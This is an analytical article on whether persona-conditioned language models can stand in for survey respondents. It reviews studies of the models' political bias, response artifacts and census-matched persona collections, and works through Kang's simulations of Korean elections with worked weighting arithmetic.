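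The benchmark has an advantage because it uses the human survey's average, which a researcher without a survey wouldn't know. It therefore tests what the personas add, but is a poor guide to what a researcher with no human data should do. Still, poststratification relies on the differences between cells. If those differences are worse than useless, finer cells and better census counts make the weights more precise but don't correct the estimates being weighted.

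*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of personas by comparing models' answers with and without them. The researchers used data from American respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and asked two small open models 31 of its questions. One version of the prompt described up to eight of a respondent's traits, including age, income, religion and ethnicity, and the other contained only the question. Across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, adding the persona brought no clear overall improvement and in many cases made the answers worse. Answers to most questions hardly changed, but distortions were much larger for a few questions and some underrepresented groups.

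The two models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, were far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the result may not apply to those newer models. Traits can help in some settings. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that in one simulation of the European Social Survey, adding the country's name to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

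### People and copies in the same MRP model

If the copies' errors came from the makeup of the sample, MRP should remove them. Gordon and colleagues tested this in *Do richer personas improve LLM survey simulation?* (2026). According to Kim, they put simulated respondents through the same MRP pipeline as their human sample, and poststratification did not change the remaining error in the distribution of answers.

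For example, suppose an electorate is half Republican and half Democratic, and 5% of Republicans and 95% of Democrats support the Democratic candidate, so true support is 50%. Survey respondents answer honestly, but only 40% of them are Republicans. A language model makes a copy of each respondent, and 19% of the Republican copies and 97% of the Democratic copies support the Democrat.

| Estimate of support for the Democrat | Unweighted | Weighted by party |
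|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 50% |
| Copies | 65.8% | 58% |
| Gap between copies and people | 6.8 points | 8 points |

Weighting improves the estimates from both samples, because both have too few Republicans. It fully corrects the human estimate and brings the copies' estimate 7.8 points closer to the truth. But the gap between the two estimates grows, because the model is least accurate for Republicans and weighting counts them more. The gap would have shrunk if the errors had been larger among the Democratic copies. Weighting does not change the errors within each party.

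One of the faults that Pew found was exaggerated differences between groups. The regression step of MRP leaves most of this exaggeration in place, even though partial pooling moves extreme cells towards the average. The regression estimates how much to pool from the data, and it pools less when answers vary less within cells and more between them, as they can in synthetic data. In the first section's example, the average of a cell of ten people got a weight of 0.29. That weight rises to 0.82 if personas within a cell agree 90% of the time, which lowers the variance within cells from 0.25 to 0.09, and cells typically differ by 20 points instead of 10. Generating a thousand personas per cell then removes almost all of the remaining pooling.

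### Opinions that fit together too well

Most of these tests examine one question at a time. Real people also combine opinions in ways that don't fit a party's platform. For example, a conservative may support abortion rights. Political scientists use the term "constraint" for the degree to which a person's opinions go together.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 language models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, on 52 attitudes. One of their measures is the share of variation explained by the single scale that best summarises all 52 answers, which is roughly like a left–right scale. That share was substantially higher for the personas than for people. The models overweighted the main scale and missed weaker patterns that cut across it.

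Barrie and Cerina then removed the part of the answers that the persona's demographic traits could predict. Constraint fell far more among the personas than among people. This suggests the models infer too much from the few facts in the description. People of the same age, race and education have had different lives, which the survey doesn't record, but the model has only the description.

Political descriptions have the same effect. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested three model families on three American surveys. Among personas, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers.

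This also limits the previous section's method of using an official result on one question to correct another. Suppose the correlation between the two questions is 0.2 among people, the answers to both vary equally between places, and the known result calls for a shift of 0.5 on the logit scale. The second question should then shift by 0.1. If the correlation is estimated from personas and comes out three times too strong, at 0.6, the second question will shift by 0.3, and the correction may add bias.

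Bang and colleagues found that common remedies, including a higher temperature (a setting that makes a model's choices more random), instructions to be diverse, and longer backstories, weakened the correlations by making individual answers less stable. On the Qwen models, consistency between answers ten days apart fell to 33–59% of the human level. A person who supports gun control and opposes higher taxes will probably hold both views next week, but the personas produced such combinations only because they answered erratically.

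Their own alternative gives each persona a stable level of political engagement, stable priorities among values, and a stable set of issues on which it departs from its party, with larger departures for less engaged personas. They also calibrate the answers to the real results, both overall and by party. When they held consistency at the human level, this method had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of model and survey they compared. But the calibration uses real answers to the questions, so the method can't show that a language model would have got them right alone.

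### Giving the model more detail

A short list of traits leaves out most of what makes people differ, so some researchers describe each person more fully. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reviews two such efforts. In one, researchers built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts. The other, Twin-2K-500, is a public dataset for making twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to a long questionnaire.

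The interview-based twins reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people reproduce their own earlier answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers when asked again, a relative accuracy of 85% means that the twins match 68%. Relative accuracy is a sensible measure for individuals, since nobody should expect a model to predict a person's answers better than the person does. But it doesn't limit the error for a group, because the wrong answers could fall evenly on both sides of a question and cancel out, or they could all favour the same party.

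*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports that even detailed twins performed worse on political questions than on other subjects, and better for moderates and more educated people. This is a problem for election estimates, which depend heavily on partisans and voters without a degree.

Adding more detail to personas may also make their behaviour less diverse. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues found this effect when they tested several kinds of models, and call it persona manifold collapse. A long description can contain many cues that point towards the same stereotype. The subtitle of Gordon and colleagues' paper, *A fidelity paradox*, refers to the related question of whether richer personas make a simulation more faithful.

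*Probable but Not Valid* found that, for most of the models it audited, predictions averaged over real profiles from the target population were closer to the human distribution of answers than predictions made without profiles. The paper recommends this method only as a cheap first estimate before collecting data. None of the models predicted a particular person's answers better than a forecast based on how often other people chose each answer. The typical spread of the models' rounded answers to a question was 0.24 to 0.59 of the human spread, depending on the model.

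### Where response error comes from

Several features of language models could produce these errors. One is post-training, which turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. A base model learns from text by a huge number of people with different views. Post-training then rewards answers that human raters or other models prefer, which can favour one style of answer and one set of opinions.

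In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of 60 American demographic groups. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people with lower incomes. The answers of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthier people, and one of these models gave answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group reduced the mismatch somewhat but did not remove it. These models are old, and newer ones may lean in a different direction. But in a more recent summary of the research, the Pew Research Center still finds that AI represents Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understates disagreement.

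Converting a model's probabilities into votes can cause errors even if the model has no political lean. Suppose it correctly estimates that a candidate has 60% support in one cell and 40% in another. If it always gives its most likely answer, every persona in the first cell will support the candidate and none in the second will, which turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap.

Drawing answers at random according to the model's probabilities would avoid this, but only if the researcher leaves those probabilities alone. Many studies use a low temperature to make answers more predictable. For a choice between two answers, temperature T divides the logit of the probability by T:

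logit(new probability) = logit(old probability) / T

Taday Morocho and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which turns a probability of 60% into 79% and one of 40% into 21%. The gap between a cell at 60% and a cell at 40% therefore grows from 20 points to 59. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a model that is overconfident after post-training will still give answers that are too uniform.

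This is why a model may give a good estimate of the percentage of a group that supports a policy, yet produce a different percentage when it answers separately as a thousand personas from that group. A 2026 paper, *Instruction-tuned language models cannot sample from distributions they can describe*, is named after this problem. A researcher can avoid part of it by recording percentages instead of votes, as long as the percentages are right.

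The format of a question also introduces errors. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2024) tested 43 models on questions from the American Community Survey and found that the order and labels of the options strongly affected the answers. Many models favoured the option labelled "A". When the researchers randomised the order, the answers moved towards an even split among the options, whatever the question.

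Randomising the order of the options is good practice, but it corrects only the lean towards one option. Suppose a model ignores the question a fifth of the time and picks the first option, and otherwise answers correctly. In a cell with 30% support, listing the candidate first gives 44%. Randomising gives 34%, which is more accurate but still too close to 50%. In a cell with 70% support, randomising gives 66%, so the gap between the two cells shrinks from 40 points to 32. Order effects therefore shrink differences between groups, while a low temperature exaggerates them, and a simulation can have both faults.

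Surveys of people also suffer from agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Language models may not share this bias, even though they could learn it from human text or from training that rewards agreeable answers. Braun, in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), tested models in English, German and Polish and found a tendency to answer "no", regardless of whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja and colleagues compared models with people on several effects of question wording. The models generally failed to reproduce the human pattern, especially after training with human feedback, and they reacted to changes that made no significant difference to people.

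A researcher can check whether the model favours "yes" or "no" regardless of the question by asking half the personas in each cell whether immigration strengthens the country and the other half whether it weakens it. If the model favours "no" by the same amount in both versions, reversing the second set of answers and averaging the two sets cancels that bias.

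## Persona collections matched to the census

Each digital twin is copied from a survey respondent, but researchers without a survey can download a ready-made population instead. In April 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a free collection of one million fictitious Korean adults, which it designed to follow official statistics. Each record includes traits such as sex, age, province, education and occupation, and short descriptions of the person's work, family and tastes.

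If the persona collection already matches the population, weights have little left to correct. An audit by Song and Hong lets us calculate the size of that correction.

### How closely the Korean collection matches

Song and Hong sorted the million records into 204 cells, one for each combination of two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces. They measured the total variation distance between the collection's cell shares and the official ones. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, and it equals the fraction of records that would have to move to another cell to match the official shares exactly.

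The collection's distance from South Korea's resident register for April 2026 was 1.81 percentage points. People aged 70 or over made up 15.2% of the collection's records, compared with 16.3% of the register. The largest error in any cell was 0.15 points, for women aged 70 or over in Seoul. The collection was closer to the 2024 census of Korean nationals, at a distance of 0.56 points.

The two figures differ partly because the register includes Koreans who live abroad and the census of nationals does not. The population also changes. The collection was only 0.75 points from the January 2025 register, but the register moved by 1.60 points over the next 15 months. Korean pollsters must weight to the current electorate, so 1.81 is the more relevant figure for an election.

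Song and Hong tried both raking and cell weighting. The table gives the distances in percentage points.

| Official source | Unweighted | After raking | After cell weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register, April 2026 | 1.81 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Register, January 2025 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Census of Korean nationals, 2024 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0 |

Raking matches only each trait's total, so some distance remains. Cell weighting was possible because no cell was empty; the smallest held 246 records. The weights were mild. For the April 2026 register, they ranged from 0.91 to 1.09 with raking and from 0.87 to 1.24 with cell weighting.

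After raking, a million records drawn at random from the 2024 census figures would usually still be 0.42 to 0.54 points away from them, so the collection is about as close to that census as a random sample would be. The match is worse for finer cells. With single years of age, 25 of the 2,754 cells are empty.

### How far new weights can move an estimate

The total variation distance also limits what weighting can do to a simulated vote. As before, p is a cell's share of the population, q is its share of the collection, and m is the average answer of its personas, between 0 and 1. Changing the weights from q to p changes the estimate by Σ(p − q)m. Separate the cells that gain weight from those that lose it:

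change = Σ₊(p − q)m − Σ₋(q − p)m

Here Σ₊ runs over the cells that gain and Σ₋ over those that lose. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the total weight gained equals the total weight lost, and each equals the total variation distance, D. The first sum is therefore at most D times the highest cell average, and the second is at least D times the lowest. The same argument with the signs reversed limits a fall in the estimate, so

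|change| ≤ D × (highest m − lowest m) ≤ D

The limit holds whether or not the personas' answers are accurate, as long as those answers stay the same when the weights change. The personas could vote like real Koreans, all lean the same way or choose at random.

If a candidate has 50% support in the real population and 60% among the personas, weighting the full collection to the April 2026 register can only move the estimate to between 58.2% and 61.8%, so at least 8.2 of the 10 points of error remain. Reaching 58.2% would require unanimous support in every cell that loses weight and unanimous opposition in every cell that gains it, and reaching 61.8% would require the reverse. If support varies between cells only from 45% to 75%, weighting can change the estimate by at most 0.54 points, and more than 9.4 points of error remain.

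Song and Hong point out that the distance limits the simulation's error only if the personas in each cell give the same average answer as the real people in it. Response error is then zero, and composition error cannot exceed D. On that assumption, the unweighted collection's error would be at most 1.81 points, the same as the margin of error of a random survey of about 2,900 people. Song and Hong did not test the assumption. In the example it is false, and the actual error is more than five times the supposed maximum.

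The figure of 1.81 points applies to all million records, but most simulations use far fewer. A random draw of 1,000 personas would average about five per cell and differ from the register by roughly 16 points through chance alone. Weighting would usually move the estimate much less than this gap allows, because a chance surplus is as likely to fall on a candidate's strong cells as on the weak ones. If the cell averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, correcting the imbalance typically moves the estimate by about 0.3 points. This reduces noise in the estimate but does not correct a political lean in the model.

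Weights can have little effect even on a set of personas that is not designed to match the population. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used 640 personas from the Korean collection, four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region, however common that combination was. It compared the personas' answers with a human survey within demographic groups. Reweighting the personas to the survey's composition barely changed the results.

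### Traits outside the audit

A persona collection can closely match the census on sex, age and province but still be wrong on other traits. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, checked more of the Korean collection against official sources and found that the share of people with a bachelor's degree was 7.1 points too high and the share with a postgraduate degree was 2.4 points too high. The total variation distance for any set of cells that includes education is therefore at least 9.5 points.

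If a candidate's support is 20 points higher among graduates than among everyone else, the surplus of graduates adds about 1.9 points to the candidate's overall support. That is slightly more than the largest change that weighting on sex, age and province could make. Official statistics record education, so adding it to the cells would remove this error.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, which documents an extended version of the collection, explains that sex, income, education and field of study each affect a persona's occupation independently. The generator ignores any additional effect of combining them, such as being a woman with an engineering degree. Bae found that women made up 29% of plant and machine operators in the collection, compared with 10% in official statistics. Only about 1% of the men aged 19 to 25 were on active military duty, although South Korea has conscription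 and Bae estimates the true figure for men aged 19 to 22 at 26% to 29%.

These mismatches bias a simulated election only if the language model's votes depend on those traits. But they show that a collection can match the census on three traits and fail to match it on others included in the same descriptions given to the model.

### Attributes written by a model

Many of the traits in a persona have no official counts. Meyer and Corneil explain in *Designing Nemotron-Personas* that NVIDIA builds its collections by drawing demographic traits from a statistical model and, in a separate step, scores for five personality traits from a bell curve. A language model then writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies, and uses these to write the longer descriptions.

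NVIDIA's field list for the extended Korean version includes blood pressure and housing type but not party or ideology. A model that votes as one of these personas has to infer the person's politics from hints in the rest of the text. For instance, the instructions describe someone with a very low openness score as traditional in their thinking.

In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how model-written content affects simulated American elections. They drew 1,000 personas per state from census data and had language models add progressively more detail.

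| Type of persona | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Age, sex, race and state | Census data on how these traits combine |
| Objective | Adds education, income, occupation and industry | A model, choosing from set categories |
| Subjective | Adds party, ideology, personality and lifestyle | A model, mostly in its own words |
| Descriptive | A free-form life story | A model, starting from the meta persona |

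In one experiment, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them. For the 2024 election, the meta personas came closest to the real result. The simulated electorate moved left as the share of model-written content grew, and with the descriptive personas every state voted Democratic. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the model had probably seen those results in training. Li and colleagues then had six models vote as personas that the other models had written, and concluded that the bias was not specific to one model. Prompts that encouraged neutrality made no substantial difference.

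Age, sex, race and state stayed the same at every level of detail, so weights based on those four traits would be the same for the meta personas and the life stories. Such weights could not undo the shift between them.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a newer model, showed the same shift. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (Li and Yao, 2026) used the meta and objective personas from nine states to simulate the 2024 election. The model predicted the right winner in eight states with the meta personas but only five with the objective ones. The objective personas' extra attributes raised the Democratic share in all nine states.

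Leaving out the model-written attributes is not enough to make a simulation accurate. In California, 98.2% of the meta personas voted for Harris, who actually won 58.7% of the vote. None voted for Trump, so no set of weights could produce any Trump votes. California still counted as one of the eight correct winners because Harris won the state, so that count does not show errors of this size.

The leftward shift could occur because the model that writes the personas invents too many liberal people, or because the model that votes treats ordinary details, such as a job in finance, as signs of liberal views. Li and Yao mention both possibilities. Swapping models between the two roles doesn't identify the cause, because all the voting models could share the same tendency.

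In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the first cause, since their experiment involved no voting. They gave language models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a person to match each set, including the person's political orientation. On average, GPT-4o made 65% of these people centrists, 35% progressives and 0.12% conservatives. GPT-3.5 invented no conservatives. The questionnaire answers were themselves simulated, based on a group of students with an average age of about 19, so some tilt to the left might be realistic, but an almost complete absence of conservatives is not.

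### When weights can correct invented attributes

Census weights can't correct a surplus of liberal personas within a cell because every persona in the cell gets the same weight. If 60% of the personas for white women aged 30 to 39 in Ohio are liberal and the true figure is 50%, doubling the cell's weight doubles the weight of liberals and conservatives alike, so the cell remains 60% liberal.

Weighting on the invented attribute itself may work, as it did for the surplus of progressives in the first section. But these weights correct only the mix of people in a persona collection, not the model's errors in predicting their votes, and a simulation can have both problems.

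Suppose the real voters in the Ohio cell are half liberal and half conservative, and that 95% of the liberals and 5% of the conservatives support the Democrat, so true support is 50%. In the simulation, support is also 95% among liberal personas, but it is 15% among conservative ones. If 60% of the personas are liberal, the estimate is 63%. Weighting liberals back to half of the cell lowers it to 55%. This removes 8 of the 13 points of error, far more than census weights could. The remaining 5 points come from the model's error in simulating conservatives' votes.

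To calculate these weights, a researcher needs to know how common each trait is in the real population. Official employment figures provide this for occupations, and Bae recommends using them to reweight analyses that depend on occupation. For values and ideology, the shares have to come from a survey of real people. Life stories are harder still, because a researcher would have to sort the personas' stories into categories, such as people who have lost a job or belong to a church, and find out how common each category is among real people.

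The personas must also include enough people from every group. The GPT-4o personas of Amidei and colleagues contain about one conservative in each set of 826. If 35% of the population were conservative, that persona would need a weight of about 290, and its answer would represent every conservative in the electorate. Weighting cannot represent a group that is missing altogether, as happens in the GPT-3.5 sets.

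Correct labels may not be enough to remove the bias either. If the conservatives a model invents are more moderate than real ones, giving them the right total weight still leaves them too moderate. Weighting on more attributes would help only if a survey also measured those attributes.

A researcher who has such a survey could use real respondents' attributes instead of inventing them. Li and Yao did this with 2,882 people from the 2024 American National Election Studies, giving GPT-4.1 ten facts about each person, such as education and income, but not party. It predicted 61% of their votes correctly. A simple logistic regression, which had the advantage of training on votes from the same survey, predicted 65% correctly, and guessing Harris every time would have been right for 53%. Using real attributes avoids the errors that come from inventing them, but the model can still predict the wrong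 vote from them.

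## Six Korean elections with census-matched agents

A researcher can assign simulated voters political views from a survey instead of letting a language model invent them. Kang (2026) did this in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* with Dynamo-K, a program that simulates South Korean elections. Each run costs about 25 cents and has 5,000 agents, which are personas that each cast one vote. Kang tried it on three presidential elections, two parliamentary elections and one set of local elections, all held between 2017 and 2025.

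Four language models separately generated the votes. The two larger ones were Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and EXAONE-4.0-32B, from LG AI Research in South Korea. The others were Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B.

### How Dynamo-K builds an electorate

Dynamo-K draws its agents from a 2% sample of the 2020 census, which includes 794,342 people of voting age. It groups these people into cells by age, sex, province, education and marital status. Of the 14 × 2 × 17 × 4 × 4 = 7,616 possible cells, 5,790 contain at least one person. Each province gets agents in proportion to its adult population, and the share of every trait is within 1.5 percentage points of the census. Simple rules then add details such as occupation, religion and main source of news.

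The census doesn't record ideology, so Kang took it from the Korean General Social Survey, using 21,055 answers from 2003 to 2023. The program finds respondents with the same age band, sex, region and education as the agent, and draws the agent's ideology from their mix of conservatives, moderates and progressives. If fewer than five respondents match, it normally uses the mix for the whole region. This is cruder than the partial pooling in MRP, because a cell's respondents get no extra weight in its odds until there are five of them, at which point they determine the odds completely.

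In the social survey, people place themselves on a five-point scale, and about a third each are conservative, moderate and progressive. Gallup Korea's long-run figures are 26% conservative, 48% moderate and 26% progressive, if people who answer "don't know" count as moderates. Kang chose the Gallup split. The program relabels agents, starting with those with weaker views, until the totals match that split.

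The language model then reads a description of each agent and of the election, and returns a vote with a short justification. The full prompt tells the model to answer as a Korean voter, not as an AI. It describes conservatives and progressives as leaning towards particular parties, and moderates as independents who have voted for both camps and judge candidates on their merits.

### How the moderates vote

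In Kang's first version, which had no safeguards against political bias, 97% of moderate agents voted for the progressive candidate. Those votes alone made up almost 47% of the total. If progressive agents also voted progressive, the candidate's share reached 73%, so a conservative could never win.

To measure how much the full prompt helped, Kang compared it with a plain one that gave only the agent's demographics and told the model to pretend to be a Korean voter. The table shows the percentage of moderate agents who voted progressive, and the mean absolute error in percentage points.

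| Election | Model | Moderates voting progressive, plain prompt | Moderates voting progressive, full prompt | Error, plain prompt | Error, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 presidential | Qwen3 | 99% | 95% | 31.6 | 13.3 |
| 2017 presidential | EXAONE | 75% | 91% | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| 2020 parliamentary | Qwen3 | 100% | 56% | 46.5 | 5.3 |
| 2020 parliamentary | EXAONE | 99% | 67% | 44.8 | 4.1 |
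| 2022 presidential | Qwen3 | 98% | 45% | 48.2 | 2.1 |
| 2022 presidential | EXAONE | 86% | 28% | 26.1 | 6.4 |
| 2024 parliamentary | Qwen3 | 2% | 44% | 49.1 | 4.4 |
| 2024 parliamentary | EXAONE | 100% | 63% | 46.4 | 3.3 |
| 2025 presidential | Qwen3 | 70% | 74% | 15.5 | 7.1 |
| 2025 presidential | EXAONE | 96% | 32% | 41.3 | 12.5 |
| Average | Both | 82% | 59% | 36.8 | 7.1 |

The full prompt cut the average error by four fifths without changing a single agent's demographics. Census weights could not have done this.

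The instructions about balance can't be credited with the whole improvement, because the plain prompt also left out the agents' ideology. Qwen3's 48-point error in 2022 under that prompt is possible only if almost the entire electorate, conservatives included, voted for the same side. EXAONE's moderates in 2017 and Qwen3's in 2025 already leaned progressive under the plain prompt and leaned further under the full one, yet the error fell by a third or more. Identifying the conservative agents in the prompt must account for much of that reduction. Running the same elections with a third prompt that gave the ideology without the balancing instructions would separate the two effects.

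Qwen3 had only 2% of moderates voting progressive in 2024, which doesn't fit the description of the problem as a progressive lean. With the same kind of prompt, it had 100% of them voting progressive in the previous parliamentary election. Without the 2024 figure, the average under the plain prompt would be 91% instead of 82%. The plain prompt consistently produced near-unanimity, usually on the progressive side. A correction that always moved votes towards conservatives would have made the 2024 estimate worse.

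Both prompts picked the right winner in seven of ten cases. That count doesn't show the very large difference in their accuracy, because the plain prompt mostly predicted progressive landslides and progressives won four of the five elections.

### What the language model adds to the labels

Under the full prompt, conservative and progressive agents almost always voted as their labels suggested. In a race between two main candidates, the progressive share is then roughly

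progressive share = 26% + 48% × r

where r is the fraction of moderates who vote progressive. With Qwen3's values of r, the formula gives 71.6% for 2017, 47.6% for 2022 and 61.5% for 2025. The simulated shares were 71.3%, 47.6% and 61.3%. For the national result of a presidential election, then, the 5,000 simulated decisions come down to one number, the split among moderates.

The best result was Qwen3's mean absolute error of 2.1 points for the 2022 election, in which the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol beat the progressive Lee Jae-myung by 0.73 points. The low error is less impressive because the simulated electorate had equal numbers of conservatives and progressives, and the prompt encouraged moderates to consider both sides equally. That design favours a close result regardless of what the model has learned about the candidates.

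A forecast that gave the two main candidates 50% each would have had an error of 2.0 points in 2022, 4.7 in 2025 and 13.9 in 2017. Its average error of 6.9 points is slightly lower than Qwen3's 7.5 for the same elections. Qwen3 did predict all three winners, which an even split can't do, but random guessing between the two main candidates would also get all three right one time in eight.

Final opinion polls had an average error of 6.1 points across the five elections in the table, close to Qwen3's 6.5, but they predicted all five winners while Qwen3 predicted three. In the 2017 and 2022 presidential elections, the polls were off by only 1.9 points.

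### Matching ideology is harder than matching demographics

Official counts show how many women in their thirties live in Busan, but surveys differ on how many Koreans are conservative. Two surveys in late 2021 differed even on whether conservatives outnumbered progressives. Jung (2022) reports that a survey of 8,077 adults found 30.4% conservatives and 22.8% progressives. A poll of 1,009 voters for the newspaper Asia Economy found 23.0% conservatives and 31.5% progressives, with 37.0% in the centre and 8.5% who didn't know.

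If 45% of Qwen3's moderates vote for Lee, as they did in 2022, and everyone outside the two camps counts as a moderate, the formula gives Lee 43.9% with the first survey's shares and 52.0% with the second's. Switching from one reasonable survey to the other moves the result by 8 points and changes the winner, even though the agents' age, sex and province still match the census.

Kang used the same 26/48/26 split for every election. If the real electorate moved left or right between 2017 and 2025, the simulation could reflect this only through its moderates' votes.

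The relabelling also changed the agents' ideology within regions. South Korea's strongest political divide is between progressive-voting Jeolla in the southwest and conservative-voting Gyeongsang in the southeast. The table compares ideology in the social survey and among the agents after relabelling, in the order conservative, moderate, progressive.

| Region | Social survey | Agents |
|---|---|---|
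| Gyeongsang | 38 / 32 / 30 | 34 / 44 / 22 |
| Jeolla | 16 / 28 / 56 | 14 / 50 / 36 |
| Seoul area | 28 / 34 / 38 | 24 / 50 / 26 |
| Chungcheong | 30 / 34 / 36 | 28 / 48 / 24 |

In Jeolla, progressives fell from a majority to 36%, and moderates became the largest group in all four regions. Some increase in moderates is reasonable, because the Gallup split counts undecided people among them. But a person in Jeolla who declines to choose a label may still vote for the Democratic Party, the main progressive party, at every election. If the language model treats such a person as a swing voter, the region's simulated vote will be too evenly split.

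The simulated parliamentary elections had this fault. Averaged over the four models, they underestimated support for the Democratic winner in South Jeolla by 29 to 32 points and for the conservative winner in Daegu, a city in Gyeongsang, by 25 to 28 points. The labels can explain part of the gap in Jeolla. If half of moderates vote progressive, the region's progressive share is 70% with the survey's mix and 61% with the agents' mix. That accounts for only 9 points, so most of the shortfall must have another cause, such as moderates in Jeolla voting too much like moderates elsewhere.

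Qwen3 also overstated the national conservative vote by about 5 points in both parliamentary elections, and wrongly predicted a conservative win each time. Kang attributes this to the flattened strongholds, on the grounds that Gyeongsang has more voters than Jeolla. But taking conservative votes away from the larger, conservative region should lower the national conservative share, so the flattening can't have caused the national error.

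The form of the ballot is a more likely cause. In these two simulations, agents chose between parties rather than named candidates. When Kang reran the 2024 election with Qwen3 and the actual candidates in 244 districts, the Democratic Party won by 124 seats to 118. In the actual election it won those districts by 155 to 86, so the rerun had the right winner but far too small a margin.

### Two models vote for the same population in 2025

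The 2025 presidential election comes close to a controlled experiment. Qwen3 and EXAONE simulated votes for the same agents, with the same ideologies, prompts and settings, so any difference between the two estimates must come from the models' responses.

| Candidate | Qwen3 | EXAONE | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Jae-myung (progressive) | 61.3% | 41.6% | 49.4% |
| Kim Moon-soo (conservative) | 38.7% | 58.4% | 41.2% |

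Qwen3 overstated Lee Jae-myung's share by 11.8 points, while EXAONE understated it by 7.8 and overstated Kim's by 17.2. The two overstatements exaggerate how far each model leaned, because the simulated ballot left out Lee Jun-seok of the Reform Party, who won 8.3% of the vote. The agents had to divide his votes, and those of minor candidates, between the two remaining candidates, whose errors would therefore add up to about 9.4 points even in a perfect simulation.

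A fairer benchmark would be the result of a two-way race between Lee Jae-myung and Kim. In a Gallup Korea poll from the last week of May 2025, 52% of Lee Jun-seok's supporters said they would back Kim in such a race and 29% said Lee Jae-myung, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DP's Lee still enjoys leads in hypothetical head-to-head races, but gap narrows* (2025). Dividing Lee Jun-seok's actual votes in that proportion gives Lee Jae-myung about 53% of the two-way vote. Against that benchmark, Qwen3 was about 8 points too high and EXAONE about 11 points too low, and the 19.7-point gap between them is the same under any benchmark.

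The moderates account for that whole difference. 74% of them backed Lee under Qwen3 and 32% under EXAONE, and because moderates had a 48% share, that 42-point gap shifts the total by 20 points. Financial News' *Lee Jae-myung surpasses 50% in bilateral match* (2025) reports that 61% of real moderates in the Gallup poll chose Lee over Kim. The 61% is out of all moderates, including those who named neither candidate, so Lee's share among those who chose one was somewhat higher. Qwen3 was therefore closer to real moderates than EXAONE was, though a company in Seoul had built EXAONE with Korean text in mind.

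Kang points out that averaging the two models gives Lee 51.5%, near the official result. That figure is also within 2 points of the two-way benchmark. Averaging works when models err in opposite directions, as they did here. In 2017, both models had more than 90% of moderates voting progressive, so an average would have kept nearly all of the error.

Putting Lee Jun-seok back on the ballot did not solve the problem. He received 13.8% from Llama, 25.0% from EXAONE and 31.8% from DeepSeek, all well above his actual 8.3%. Under EXAONE, Lee Jae-myung's share dropped to 31.1%, further from his actual share than before.

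### The candidate who disappeared in 2017

The 2017 simulation, by contrast, underestimated support for third candidates. Ahn Cheol-soo, a centrist, won 21.4% of the real vote but 0.9% in Qwen3's simulation. The progressive winner, Moon Jae-in, got 71.3% in the simulation, compared with 41.1% in the election.

Kang searched for Ahn's name in the agents' written justifications and found that the models underestimated his support for different reasons. Under EXAONE, only 0.7% of agents mentioned Ahn, but 97% of those who did voted for him. Under Qwen3, 10.6% mentioned him, but only 7.4% of those voted for him. His highest vote share under any model was 9.2%, with DeepSeek.

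Kang then rewrote the description of the election for Qwen3. The new version listed Ahn first, described his promises as fully as those of his two main rivals, and presented the contest as a three-way race, as polls had shown before the vote. Ahn's share rose to 18.8%, and the mean absolute error fell from 13.3 points to 5.1. Because Kang made all three changes together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fuller description and how much from listing Ahn first. Kang also made the changes after learning that the simulation had underestimated Ahn.

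Reweighting the agents could hardly have produced the same result. Ahn's 0.9% share was about 45 of 5,000 agents, and they would have needed about 24 times their normal weight to bring Ahn to 21.4%.

### Young men and young women

Kang also compared the agents with exit polls group by group. In 2022 Yoon had the support of 58.7% of men and 33.8% of women in their twenties, according to Asia Economy's *20th Presidential Election, 0.7% Point Difference 'Neck-and-Neck'*. This 24.9-point gap was by far the widest in any age group, according to Axios' *Gender divide between young people shakes South Korean politics* (2022). Qwen3 and EXAONE, the most accurate models for that election, produced gaps of only 6.0 to 6.8 points.

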